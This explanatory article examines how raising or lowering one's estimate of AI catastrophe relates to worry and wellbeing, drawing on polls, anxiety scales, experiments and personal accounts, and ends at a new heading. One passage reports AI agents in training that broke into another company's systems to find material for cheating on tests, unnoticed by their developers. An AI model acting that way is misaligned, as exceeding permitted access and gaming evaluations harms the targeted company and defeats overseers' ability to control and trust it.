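# How changing one's mind about AI catastrophe affects wellbeing

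## Credence, worry and wellbeing: what can change when a belief changes

AI existential risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener raised early versions of the concern, and it became widely known in May 2023, when hundreds of AI researchers and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Some people who follow the subject come to think a catastrophe is fairly likely, then raise or lower their estimates in response to new arguments and events. Researchers have studied how these changes affect people's worry, mood and daily life far less than they have studied whether the estimates are right.

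Informed people disagree widely about the risk itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review of general-purpose AI, traces the disagreement to three open questions: whether AI systems will become capable of undermining human control, whether they will tend to use that capability, and whether people will deploy them in settings that give them the opportunity. Doubting any one of these is enough to arrive at a low estimate. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that their opinions clustered around two views of AI, as a tool that people can switch off or as an agent with its own drives. No catastrophe of this kind has ever happened, so nobody can settle the disagreement by counting past cases. Arguments about the risk can also become outdated as AI changes. A 2023 essay in The Conversation called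 fears of catastrophe overblown, partly because AI applications at the time carried out specific tasks and did not plan, which no longer describes newer systems.

### Credence and updating

A credence is how likely a person thinks a claim is to be true, on a scale from 0 to 1 or as a percentage. A person's credence in an AI catastrophe is half-jokingly called p(doom). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that there is no standard method for calculating it; each figure sums up one person's judgement about how fast AI will develop, how hard it is to control and how well governments will respond. An update is a change of credence, up or down, in response to an argument or evidence.

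Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the amount by which new evidence should change a credence. It is easiest to use with odds. A 10% credence that catastrophe is coming equals odds of 1 to 9. Suppose someone with that credence learns something that is twice as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Multiplying the odds by two gives 2 to 9, which is 2 chances in 11, or about 18%.

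Counting cases gives the same result. Suppose 10 of 100 equally likely futures contain the catastrophe, and the evidence appears in 8 of those 10 and in 36 of the other 90, making it twice as common (80% against 40%) in the futures with a catastrophe. If the evidence appears, 44 futures remain possible and 8 of them contain the catastrophe, which is again 18%. If it doesn't appear, only 2 of the remaining 56 do, and the person's credence should fall below 4%. Weighted by how likely each outcome is, the two credences average 10%, so the person should expect no change on average before learning whether the evidence has appeared.

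The same evidence changes people's credence by different amounts, depending on where they started. Evidence that doubles the odds of catastrophe would take one person from 50% to 67% and another from 1% to just under 2%. Ten commentators who repeat one result have supplied only one piece of evidence, though a reader who sees all ten in an evening may find it hard to treat them that way.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a poll of the audience at a Harvard book talk in which Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that sufficiently advanced AI threatens human extinction. Of the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, 61% chose the same percentage band both times, and the average answer rose by about 6 points. The median rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, but reading this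 as a 20-point shift would overstate how much the audience changed its views. Soares was also one of the study's two authors, there was no comparison audience, and some listeners may have felt they ought to look persuaded.

### Why two p(doom) figures may not be comparable

A p(doom) figure given without explanation doesn't specify the outcome, time horizon or conditions it assumes. The outcome may be extinction, or it may include a world in which people survive but AI systems govern. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore treats existential catastrophe as a family of endpoints and warns against directly combining estimates that rest on different endpoints, time horizons or conditions. Isaac King's essay *Stop talking about p(doom)* lists some of the term's meanings, including the probability that AI kills everyone within five to ten years, within 80 to 200 years, or, if superintelligence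 arrives, soon afterward. King thinks people who want to reduce the risk should stop using the term.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) shows how much estimates of the same outcome depend on the time span and the assumed pace of AI progress. The outcome was an AI-caused catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. The median expert put the chance at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and at 1%, 5% and 10% if progress by 2030 is rapid. Someone who shared the median view throughout could therefore truthfully answer 0.08% or 10%, a 125-fold difference, without changing their mind.

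Policy is the condition that people most often leave unstated when they give a p(doom). Kestin and Soares told their audience to assume that AI companies would proceed largely without outside interference. A listener might put the danger at 70% in that case and at 10% if governments step in effectively, and think the two cases equally likely. This listener's overall p(doom) is 40%, but their answer to the Harvard question should be 70%. The assumption may partly explain why the audience's median was already 50% before the talk, when AI researchers who answered a nearly identical question without that assumption in 2023 had a median of 5%. The book's title had presumably also drawn a worried crowd, which would explain more of the gap.

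Question wording alone can make the probabilities people report inconsistent. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the survey that produced the 5%, other respondents estimated the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 10%, although this is only one way AI could cause that outcome and so should be no more likely than the general case.

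A person frightened by an expert's 70% may be reacting to a conditional estimate whose condition the headline left out. If someone lowers their own estimate after learning that others count only extinction, their belief hasn't changed, because they are now answering a different question.

### Concern, distress and wellbeing are not the same as credence

Pollsters use "concern" to mean the judgement that something is a serious problem, which a respondent can make while feeling calm. Concern is also a poor guide to credence. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* included ratings of how much concern various AI scenarios deserved, with the caveat that a high rating might mean "likely", "disastrous" or both. Among Field's experts, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth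 must have held both views, which are consistent because a risk can be smaller than people generally claim and still deserve attention.

Worry is repeatedly thinking about what might go wrong. Distress is unpleasant feeling that is strong or lasting enough to burden a person, whether or not it amounts to a disorder. Wellbeing, the broadest of the three, is how well a life goes for the person living it. Researchers gauge it by mood, life satisfaction and sense of purpose.

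An engineer who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 50% might find the problem absorbing at work, sleep well and be saving for a house. Her younger brother, who puts it at 2%, might lie awake picturing it, reread the same threads at three in the morning and have stopped seeing friends. Both would tell a pollster that they are very concerned. Neither has made an obvious mistake about probability, since even a 2% chance of catastrophe is substantial, and he may disagree with only one step of her reasoning. An argument that lowered his credence to 1% might or might not let him sleep.

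### What the instruments measure, and what they miss

*A Brief Measure for Assessing Generalized Anxiety Disorder* (Spitzer, Kroenke and colleagues, 2006) introduced the GAD-7, a short anxiety questionnaire. Respondents rate how often seven problems have bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"). The problems include being unable to stop or control worrying and feeling afraid that something awful might happen. Totals run from 0 to 21, with 5, 10 and 15 as the thresholds for mild, moderate and severe anxiety.

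A high total does not by itself establish a diagnosis. Mental health professionals interviewed 965 of the patients in the study and found the disorder in 73. A score of 10 or more was 5.1 times as likely in a patient who had the disorder as in one who did not. By Bayes' rule, multiplying the starting odds of 73 to 892 by 5.1 gives a high scorer a 29% chance of having the disorder. The other 71% of high scorers may still have had a difficult two weeks, and in the study higher scores were associated with worse functioning at every step up the scale.

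The larger gap here is that no item on the GAD-7 covers what a person is worried about. The engineer's brother might score 14 because of AI or because of his rent. Each score also covers two weeks, so the effect of reading an alarming paper on Monday is mixed with that of thirteen other days. Spitzer and colleagues left it to later treatment studies to test how well the scale detects change, which a study of belief changes would need it to do.

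The PHQ-9, the companion questionnaire for depression, has nine items on symptoms such as low mood, loss of interest, and problems with sleep and appetite over the same two weeks. Spitzer and colleagues gave their patients an eight-item version that left out the question on suicidal thoughts. Depression and anxiety scores were strongly correlated (0.75), but 99 of the 169 patients with severe anxiety scores did not have severe depression scores. A study that used only the GAD-7 could therefore miss someone who responded to a higher p(doom) with hopelessness rather than fear. Both questionnaires also measure only symptoms, so a person who scores zero may find life pointless or very satisfying.

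Researchers usually measure life satisfaction with a single question that asks people to rate their satisfaction with life overall from 0 to 10. This covers more than symptom measures do, but the rating can stay at 8 through a month of bad nights, and a person may be satisfied with life as it is while expecting it to be cut short. To follow daily mood, researchers prompt people several times a day, often by phone, to report how they feel at that moment. This method is the most likely to detect a change in mood on the evening after bad news, but it is poor at measuring a sense of purpose. Someone who gives up a comfortable job to work on AI safety may feel worse from day to day and still consider her life better.

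### Why a correlation cannot show what an update does

A correlation between people's credence in AI catastrophe and their anxiety doesn't show how much one person's anxiety would change if her credence changed. Suppose a survey finds Ana at 10% with a GAD-7 anxiety score of 4 and Ben at 50% with a score of 12, and several hundred other people fall along the line between them. Ana's score would not necessarily rise by eight points if she updated from 10% to 50%.

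Ben, however, may have scored 12 for years before he heard of AI risk. An anxious temperament may have drawn him to alarming arguments or made them more convincing. Or something else may have raised both his credence and his anxiety score, such as a job that AI threatens or several hours a day of AI news. The survey may also miss a real effect if the people most hurt by the subject have stopped reading about it and don't answer questionnaires on it. Even if Ben's belief did cause his anxiety, he has lived with 50% for some time, while Ana would have just reached it, and the initial effect may be larger or smaller than the lasting one.

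Studies of belief alone already give reason for caution about inferring cause from correlation. In Field's survey, experts who knew the term "instrumental convergence" (the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same means, such as self-preservation) were less inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated. Field also randomly assigned each participant to read one of four short texts, including a neutral news story, and answers barely changed whichever text they read. The correlation alone would have suggested that reading about the arguments raises concern, but there was no clear sign of this in the experiment, though a few minutes' reading is a weak test of what years of familiarity might do.

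Before the Harvard talk, people's familiarity with the subject had no significant relation to their p(doom) estimates. About an hour later, the more familiar gave lower estimates, because newcomers had raised theirs while the self-described experts had mostly kept theirs the same. A researcher who polled the room only at the end could have concluded that learning about AI risk lowers one's p(doom). Kestin and Soares avoided that error by asking the same people before and after the talk. They asked about credence, confidence and priorities, but not mood. Average confidence rose from 2.7 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, but without data on mood, the poll cannot show whether a grim estimate is harder to live with when one is sure of it or when one thinks it might be wrong.

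To learn how an update affects mood, researchers would have to measure the credence and mood of the same people before and after it, and continue long enough to see whether any effect lasts. Ideally, they would randomly assign who sees the new argument. Even then, they would need to distinguish three possibilities that a single correlation can't separate. The update may change how a person feels. The person's existing mood may affect the update by making some arguments more persuasive than others. Mood may also improve without any change in credence, so that someone who used to lose sleep over a 50% chance of catastrophe sleeps well while still believing the chance is 50%.

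## How common and how severe distress about AI risk is

Nobody knows how many people are distressed by the thought of an AI catastrophe. Pollsters have asked large samples of the public whether they are concerned, and psychologists have given anxiety scales to smaller groups, but those scales mostly cover fears other than AI catastrophe. The most detailed figures on distress come from about a hundred responses by people who work on problems of this kind.

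### The alarm of September 2026

Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) found that 52% of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life in June 2026, the same share as in 2023 and up from 37% in 2021. Between 2023 and 2026, the share rose from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans. Respondents could have had any effect of AI in mind, including job losses. In a YouGov poll earlier in 2026, 41% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that a technology would end the human race, but the question was not about AI.

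In early September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician who had helped train models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* identifies this as the line that spread. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and estimated the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. Both men added that current models could not cause extinction.

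*AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) reported that the post drew over 110 million views within days and described the reaction as an online panic. It also noted that such estimates were not new in the field. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, had put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, and Elon Musk had gone as high as 20%. Readers who already knew these figures learned little from another one, but those who had thought of extinction by AI as a film plot learned that people inside the companies believed in it, and had good reason to raise their own estimates.

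Reassuring news followed almost immediately. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that the heads of rival AI companies agreed within days that development should slow down, while Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, condemned predictions of armageddon as irresponsible. People polled in the middle of the month had probably heard both alarming and reassuring news.

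### What pollsters asked

Five polls came out before the end of the month. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reported one that Public First, a London research firm, ran for Politico. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported one by CBS News and the polling company YouGov, and The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reported one by Reuters and Ipsos. The other two were YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), done with The Economist, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

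| Poll | Dates in September 2026 | US adults | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First, in The Blaze | 13–15 | 2,064, online | Risk that AI will destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 | 2,051 | Worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most worry |
| Reuters/Ipsos, in The Straits Times | 17–20 | 1,277, online | Worry that AI companies have not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society | 73% worry |
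| Economist/YouGov | 18–21 | National poll | Seriousness of the risks of AI | "Very serious" for 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents, 29% of Republicans |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released on the 30th | National poll | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |

Only the Politico question is about how likely people think an AI catastrophe is. If those who chose its top answer meant it literally, some 45 million American adults think AI will almost certainly destroy humanity. People who were nearly certain of that, and expected it soon, would presumably stop paying into their pensions, and there is no sign that tens of millions did. The reported answers give no time span, so some respondents may have been thinking of the distant future. Others probably chose the strongest answer available to express alarm or distrust.

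Quinnipiac's 73% can't be compared with the 41% that YouGov found earlier in the year, because the wording differs too much. People can more easily be concerned that AI "could potentially threaten" survival, as Quinnipiac put it, than that it will end the human race. Many of Quinnipiac's respondents may also have been thinking of people misusing AI rather than of losing control of it. When asked which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so.

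Answers changed little when pollsters repeated a question. The share of Americans who told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. Each figure has a margin of error of about 3 points, which gives the difference a margin of about 4, so the rise could be chance. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. Neither question mentions extinction, so the probability people assign to an AI catastrophe could have risen sharply without changing their answers.

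YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* tracks concern about extinction over a longer period. The share of liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Both groups had lived through the same progress in AI, so political loyalties probably influenced who became concerned, or who was willing to tell a pollster so. Pew Research Center had already found a similar split in June, so much of the liberal increase may well have come before Coxon's post.

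Many people also worry about AI on behalf of others. *What's scaring people about AI?*, by Travis M., describes an October 2025 study of 403 US adults in which 55% expressed high concern about AI's effects on society and 35% about its effects on their own lives. Only 2.4% were more concerned for themselves than for society. The participants' leading concerns were misinformation, scams and authoritarian control. If they had been thinking mainly of extinction, they should have given similar answers to both questions, because extinction would kill them along with everyone else.

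### Whether the public's mood changed

None of the September results in the table measure mood, sleep or anxiety symptoms. Two of the questions include the word "worry", but a person can say yes to a pollster without having thought about AI before or thinking about it again.

YouGov asks Americans every week how they are feeling, and the answers from August and October could be compared with those from the weeks around Coxon's post. Nobody appears to have published that comparison, so there is no evidence on whether the episode changed the national mood.

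Even if the share of Americans reporting stress stayed flat, the news could still have distressed many people. If it made 2% of adults miserable for a week, that would be about five million people, but the share reporting stress would rise by at most 2 points, which is within the margin of error for a sample of 1,500. The midterm campaign was also under way and could have raised or lowered the same figures. A flat result could rule out a terrible week for a fifth of the country. To find the people who did have one, researchers would have needed a before-and-after survey like the one at the Harvard talk, with added questions about symptoms.

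### Who takes the darkest view

For *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano surveyed 402 US residents in June 2023, a month after the public statement on extinction risk. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and randomly assigned some to talk to a chatbot for at least ten minutes before the survey. Most participants disagreed with the gloomiest statements about AI. Those who were lonelier or scored higher on neuroticism, a lasting tendency towards negative emotions, viewed AI's large-scale impact less favorably. Those who were more agreeable, were more comfortable with technology or had better "social health", which combined sociability, social competence and self-esteem, viewed it more favorably.

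The survey partly measured worry, so these results don't show that lonely or neurotic people have a higher p(doom). The statements used to measure p(doom) included "I worry that AI will take over the world" (Hedrih, 2026, *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*). Someone who is calm about a 50% chance of catastrophe would disagree with that sentence, while someone who lies awake over a 2% chance would agree. People who describe themselves as anxious are also likely to agree with almost any sentence that begins "I worry". The personality questionnaire had ten items for five traits, so each participant's neuroticism score depended on two answers.

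The link between temperament and worry about AI may still be real. If so, some of the people most troubled by AI risk would worry about something else if they had never heard of it, and might do the same if their p(doom) fell. A single survey cannot show how many people this applies to.

Researchers have built scales for "AI anxiety", but these cover fears more ordinary than catastrophe. *Translation and validation of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale in German* defines AI anxiety as fear of the challenges AI brings to a person's own life. Among 3,270 German adults in January 2025, the average score was 69.6 on a scale from 21 to 147, somewhat below the midpoint. Retired people had some of the highest averages, although they have no jobs to lose to AI, which suggests that unfamiliarity with the technology plays a part. Someone who expects to die in an AI catastrophe but enjoys learning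 to use new software might score low.

*Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)*, a questionnaire study of 300 people, reports that 96% had a "fear of death", which the paper links to advances in AI. One of the items, to which 90% of participants said yes, reads "I often think about death, and this causes me anxiety". The item doesn't mention AI, so a yes from someone with a sick parent counts the same as a yes from someone who has just read about superintelligence. Without a comparison group that answered the same items outside a study of AI, the 96% figure doesn't show how many people fear death because of AI.

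### What therapists report

By the autumn of 2026, AI had become a common subject in therapy, at least in some places. The Week's *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* collected therapists' accounts from The New York Times and Deseret News. Candice Thompson, who practices in Silicon Valley, said that clients' fears about AI had become a regular part of her working day, even among clients outside the technology industry. She said she had never seen an existential threat like it in her career. Yuxin Sun, a psychologist, attributed some people's dread to a sense of having lost control and meaning. Clients also worried about their jobs, their privacy and AI's use of natural resources.

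Such accounts show that the distress exists and that it reaches people with no professional stake in AI, but they can't show how common it is. If AI came up with 12 of a therapist's 40 clients, the resulting 30% would describe only people who wanted therapy, could pay for it and lived near the companies building the technology. A few of the 12 might have mentioned AI only in passing. Journalists writing about AI anxiety also look for therapists who have noticed it, so therapists whose clients don't bring it up are unlikely to be interviewed.

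A rise in how often clients mention AI is hard to interpret too, because clients talk about what is in the news, and AI was in the news every day in September 2026. A therapist also can't easily tell whether Coxon's thread frightened a client or the client was already anxious and had found something new to worry about.

*Artificial intelligence anxiety*, a psychiatric review from August 2026, lists "existential and catastrophic anxiety about the future" as one of five kinds of AI anxiety, along with others such as fear of losing one's job. The reviewers think that a low tolerance of uncertainty and a tendency to interpret uncertain events as catastrophic may reinforce this existential anxiety. They also note that it can develop from media reports and warnings from prominent experts, without any direct experience of AI. Their discussion of it gives no figure for how many people have it.

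In practice, the kinds of distress overlap. *Effects of Large Language Model–Based Offerings on the Well-Being of Students*, based on interviews from late 2024, quotes a student who said "We are doomed" and spoke of deep despair, then asked what there was left to do if AI could do everything better. Another student described people losing their skills and motivation, then said this might be the end for humanity. Neither passage mentions AI killing anyone. Even a good argument that extinction is unlikely would not have solved the problem these students described.

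### People who work on the problem

In 2026 Spencer Greenberg, founder of the self-improvement site ClearerThinking.org, surveyed people working on what he considers the world's most important neglected problems. He presented the results on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers with social impact. Between about 60 and 110 people answered each question, because some questions were optional and some respondents dropped out. Most were between 25 and 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years. Some worked on animal welfare or on building the effective altruism community (a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good), so the results do not describe AI safety alone.

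Respondents picked the psychological challenges they faced from a list, and the median respondent picked six. The most common was difficulty switching off from work, at 68%, followed by imposter syndrome (the fear of secretly not being good enough) at 60%, burnout at 59%, guilt at 56%, and anxiety or worry at 54%. Fewer reported hopelessness or depression (29%) or fear of death (22%). About half (52%) said the challenges reduced their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving.

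But very few respondents appeared to have generalized anxiety disorder or major depression. Luisa Rodriguez, the podcast's host, asked whether the questionnaires might be missing something. Greenberg answered that those two disorders are particular patterns that don't cover everything that can be hard on a person. Someone who works until midnight, feels guilty on holiday and thinks about quitting every few months may not meet the criteria for either.

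With so few respondents, chance alone could put the 45% off by 9 to 13 points in either direction. Selection bias is a bigger problem, because people who find their work psychologically hard have more reason to fill in a long survey about it. But those who found it hardest may have left the field, and the survey covered only people still in it. Nobody can tell from the answers which effect was larger.

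The individual items are also too broad to show how many respondents were distressed about AI risk. The 54% who reported anxiety or worry around their work could include people who dread presenting to a manager as well as people who dread extinction. Fear of death is closer to the subject, and fewer than a quarter of respondents reported it, but that group could also include people who work on other causes, such as animal welfare, and whose fear has nothing to do with AI.

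Rodriguez spoke to a couple of therapists who mostly treat people working on existential risks. In their experience, people often feel a kind of high at first from discovering something important to work on, and some then slide into a chronic, low-grade state of emergency. They check news sites and X compulsively and feel unable to slow down. Greenberg described this kind of hypervigilance as preparation for drastic action, which is useful in a short crisis but bad for body and mind when it lasts for months.

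A psychotherapist with clients in AI safety has described several recurring problems in short sketches of individuals. An engineer working on aging decides that AI will bring either extinction or utopia, quits his job because it seems pointless, and wonders whether to keep flossing. A woman who can't find out whether she has one year left or five grows more anxious when her own therapist treats her fear as irrational. A computer scientist finds the arguments for danger sound, but sees eminent colleagues dismiss them and no longer knows whether she is overreacting. The other sketches describe a researcher whose family doesn't share his preoccupation, a student who burns out, and a graduate so intimidated by the talent in the field that he finds it hard even to try. When he does apply, every organization rejects him.

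These are a clinician's observations of people who came for help, so they cannot show how common each problem is. They do suggest that changing one's estimate of AI risk would affect some of the problems more directly than others. The engineer's despair follows from a belief about the future, while the computer scientist suffers because she cannot settle on one. The graduate would probably feel just as intimidated with a p(doom) of 1%.

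### The stakes or the job

The strain that Greenberg found may come from the prospect of catastrophe or from the kind of jobs these people have. Trouble switching off, imposter syndrome and burnout are common complaints wherever ambitious young people compete for a small number of good positions. Many who want a career in AI safety move between fellowships and grants that last a few months, and have to compete again each time. Of 647 alumni of nine fellowships in AI safety and governance, 21.5% had done another such fellowship. MATS, a well-known training program for researchers, accepted about 15% of its applicants around 2024 and has more recently accepted 4% to 7%. People in the field may also attribute their exhaustion to AI risk rather than to stressful jobs because they find that explanation more flattering.

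Some of Greenberg's figures are close to those for early-career academics, the obvious comparison group. In one survey, 51% of academics had considered leaving because of mental health concerns related to their work, while 45% of Greenberg's respondents had considered cutting back or leaving. Other figures are harder to compare because Greenberg's measures were broader. Another study found that 42% of academics had frequent imposter thoughts, whereas Greenberg's 60% includes anyone who picked the problem from a list, however rarely it troubled them. Studies of academics have found anxiety symptoms in 17% to 39%, with some counting only clinically significant symptoms, whereas Greenberg's 54% includes any anxiety or worry around work. Greenberg found very few people with a disorder, so the academics may even have been worse off by clinical standards.

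Academia is known for poor mental health, so finding similar strain in AI safety is still concerning. People who think the stakes contribute to this strain argue that academics suffer from bad pay and a shortage of permanent posts, whereas AI safety shows similar strain despite having plenty of money. But that money often comes as a well-paid fellowship that ends in three months, so people still lack job security. The psychotherapist quoted above reported seeing the problems far more often in AI safety clients than in others. This is some evidence that the stakes matter, though the comparison is informal and the other clients may have had steadier jobs.

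The stakes could also harm people's wellbeing by leading them to overwork. Rodriguez described thinking that every hour spent on board games or on vacation is an hour not spent reducing existential risk. Someone who believes this will work longer hours and may burn out like an overworked lawyer, though the original cause is a belief about catastrophe. Rodriguez added that, on reflection, part of her simply wants people to admire how hard she works. Motives this mixed will be hard to separate with a questionnaire given to a hundred people.

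Greenberg's survey included people who work on factory farming, who also face suffering on an enormous scale, but not a threat to their own lives. If they have as much trouble switching off as people who work on AI, fear for one's own survival cannot be the main reason for it. The sample was too small to settle this, because with 40 people in each group, a gap of less than about 20 points could easily be chance. Comparing people who have the same kind of job but different estimates of the risk would be more informative, such as researchers on one-year contracts with a p(doom) of 5% and others with 60%.

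Changing their minds about AI risk may not help people much if their distress comes mainly from something else. A researcher whose main worry is a grant that runs out in March would get little relief from an argument that lowered her estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe from 40% to 10%. She might feel worse, because she could then fear that she had been wrong about AI and wasted her career on it, a fear Rodriguez also named. A permanent contract might help her more, even if her estimate stayed at 40%.

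## What people report after changing their minds about AI risk

Short texts about AI risk have barely changed experts' estimates of it, while newcomers to the subject change their minds more easily. At least two experiments measured both people's feelings and their beliefs about the risk, but only within a single sitting. The evidence on longer periods comes from what people have said and written about themselves.

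### Whether arguments change estimates

The experts Field surveyed rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", before and after reading one of four short texts. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here meant AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists. The first text was a summary of the dangers by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook. The second was an influential warning by Bill Joy, mostly about other technologies. The third, by Leopold Aschenbrenner, was a dramatic scenario set in the near future. The fourth was a neutral WIRED news story.

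The experts' answers barely changed, and the slight rise in concern could have been due to chance. Only 87 of the 111 experts continued past the reading, or about 22 per text, which is too few to detect a modest effect. Field also asked about agreement rather than probability, so an expert could have raised their estimate of the probability of catastrophe from 20% to 40% and given the same answers both times. Field didn't ask how the reading made anyone feel.

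Newcomers at the Harvard talk moved much further. Kestin and Soares found that of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, 9 raised their estimates within about an hour and none lowered them, for an average rise of 12 points. The 15 also became more confident, by 0.8 points on the five-point scale.

Other studies of the public measured concern. In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, 1,794 people in the US, the UK and Australia each read one of several stories about AI risks, and concern rose whichever story they read. Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety and was looking for messages that work, got a similar result from short explainers in *Effective AI Outreach*, a pilot study of 100 people. Neither result shows that readers were distressed.

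People may not be more alarmed when they are told that a threat from AI is closer. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a March 2024 experiment in which people read that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. Those who read that it was imminent were not significantly more alarmed than those given a distant date. This is surprising, because many participants could expect to retire before 2060. They may not have believed the date. Extinction could also be different, because retirement wouldn't protect anyone from it.

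Some people may protect their mood by avoiding the subject and never changing their minds. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the theme least likely to mobilize them, while jobs and children were the most likely to. They argue that people defend themselves against reminders of death by minimizing or rejecting the message. But a message about extinction would also fail to mobilize people who had considered it calmly and found it far-fetched, and the test wasn't designed to tell the two groups apart.

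### Experiments that measured belief and emotion

In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, Johanna describes an experiment she ran with 1,200 Americans for a master's degree at Oxford. Three groups each read a different article on how advanced AI could lead to catastrophe: one was frightening, one was hopeful and stressed efforts to reduce the risk, and one moved from fear to hope. A control group read none of them. Participants then reported the emotions they felt while reading, rated the risk from 1 to 7, and estimated how likely a catastrophe was within five and ten years.

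The frightening article raised perceived risk the most. Among its readers, 9% called the existential risk extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. The mixed article had a smaller effect and the hopeful one the smallest. Johanna concluded that fear was the main reason the frightening article worked, and that it would have worked even better if readers had found it as credible as the others. But she randomly assigned only the articles and not how afraid readers felt, so they may have raised their estimates because they were afraid, or become afraid because the article had convinced them. She advises caution about her results, partly because she tested many things without firm hypotheses.

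*Exposure to the Concept of AI-Only Social Media (AOSM) Concept Increases Perception* reports a smaller experiment, run soon after the launch of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The researchers randomly assigned 170 Americans to read about such networks or about ways AI can serve people. Those who read about the networks saw AI as more of an existential threat, and anxiety about AI showed a similar pattern. The effect on perceived threat came largely from people who used AI tools heavily.

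These are group averages, so the people who came to see AI as a greater threat were not necessarily the ones who became more anxious. The comparison article may also have reassured its readers, which would explain part of the gap between the groups. Both experiments measured feelings right after the reading, so they can't show whether any anxiety lasted.

None of these studies measured people's mood after giving them an argument that the risk was lower than they thought. Even in Johanna's hopeful article, people read that AI might cause a catastrophe, which many of them had probably not thought much about before. An experiment on relief would need to start with people who were already worried.

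Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that people who read apocalyptic warnings about AI remained alert to its present harms (University of Zurich, 2025). This is evidence against the idea that fear of extinction pushes out smaller worries about AI.

### When people become more convinced and more distressed

People who have written about becoming more convinced of the danger from AI describe different effects on their mood. Some became distressed, some were excited and some felt much as before. Others grew calmer over the years while still taking the danger just as seriously.

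In 2023 a content writer who posts as bethhw asked for help on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for the movement. She had first worried that ChatGPT would take her job, then came across an interview with Geoffrey Hinton and began to worry that AI would kill her. Looking for a less bleak view, she found a podcast with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic researchers in the field. She spent a month searching for a moderate expert consensus without finding one. By the time she wrote, she was using every free moment to look up other people's timelines and p(doom) figures. She compared this to getting diagnoses from about 30 doctors. She found it very hard to motivate herself to save money, look after her mental health or find a job she liked.

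Her estimate had clearly gone up, but it hadn't settled, and she wrote that she had no idea what to believe. She had found some reassurance in a survey of researchers whose median estimate was about 5%, far below the figures she had been hearing, but she kept searching. She also felt there was nothing she could do. She couldn't talk to her friends or family, who thought the idea was ridiculous and had seen her panic about other worst cases. She described herself as prone to existential anxiety. Some of these burdens would have remained even if someone had convinced her that the chance was 5%.

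Several similar accounts date from the summer of 2026, after AI agents that OpenAI was training broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to look for information that would help them cheat on tests. No one at OpenAI knew they were doing it. In Flourish's *Why I've changed my view on AI in the last 3 months* (2026), a blogger recalls being "visibly shaken" by the news and spending that evening curled up. In *Alone again facing the possibility of AI takeover*, another writer describes feeling shaken and lonely after METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, published a report on the incident.

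People repeatedly report loneliness. *The particular loneliness of believing this* compares the experience to that of astronauts who see the Earth from orbit and come home to find that nobody else has changed. This loneliness depends partly on what other people believe, so it could ease if friends came to share the fear, even though the future would look no safer.

In *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a video maker at an AI safety organization describes their reaction to the same incident. They had previously put p(doom) at 5% to 15%, mostly by gut feeling and partly because they wanted a view they could tolerate emotionally. After the incident, they came to see a serious loss of control as the default outcome unless society responds, though they thought such a response more likely than not. This was "a calming realisation" in some ways, because they no longer had to reconcile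 arguments for danger with a gut sense that nothing like it could happen. They were also frightened, and felt more confident that their work was worthwhile. A single distress score taken before and after might have shown no change, because the calm and the fear could offset each other.

### When the news is exciting

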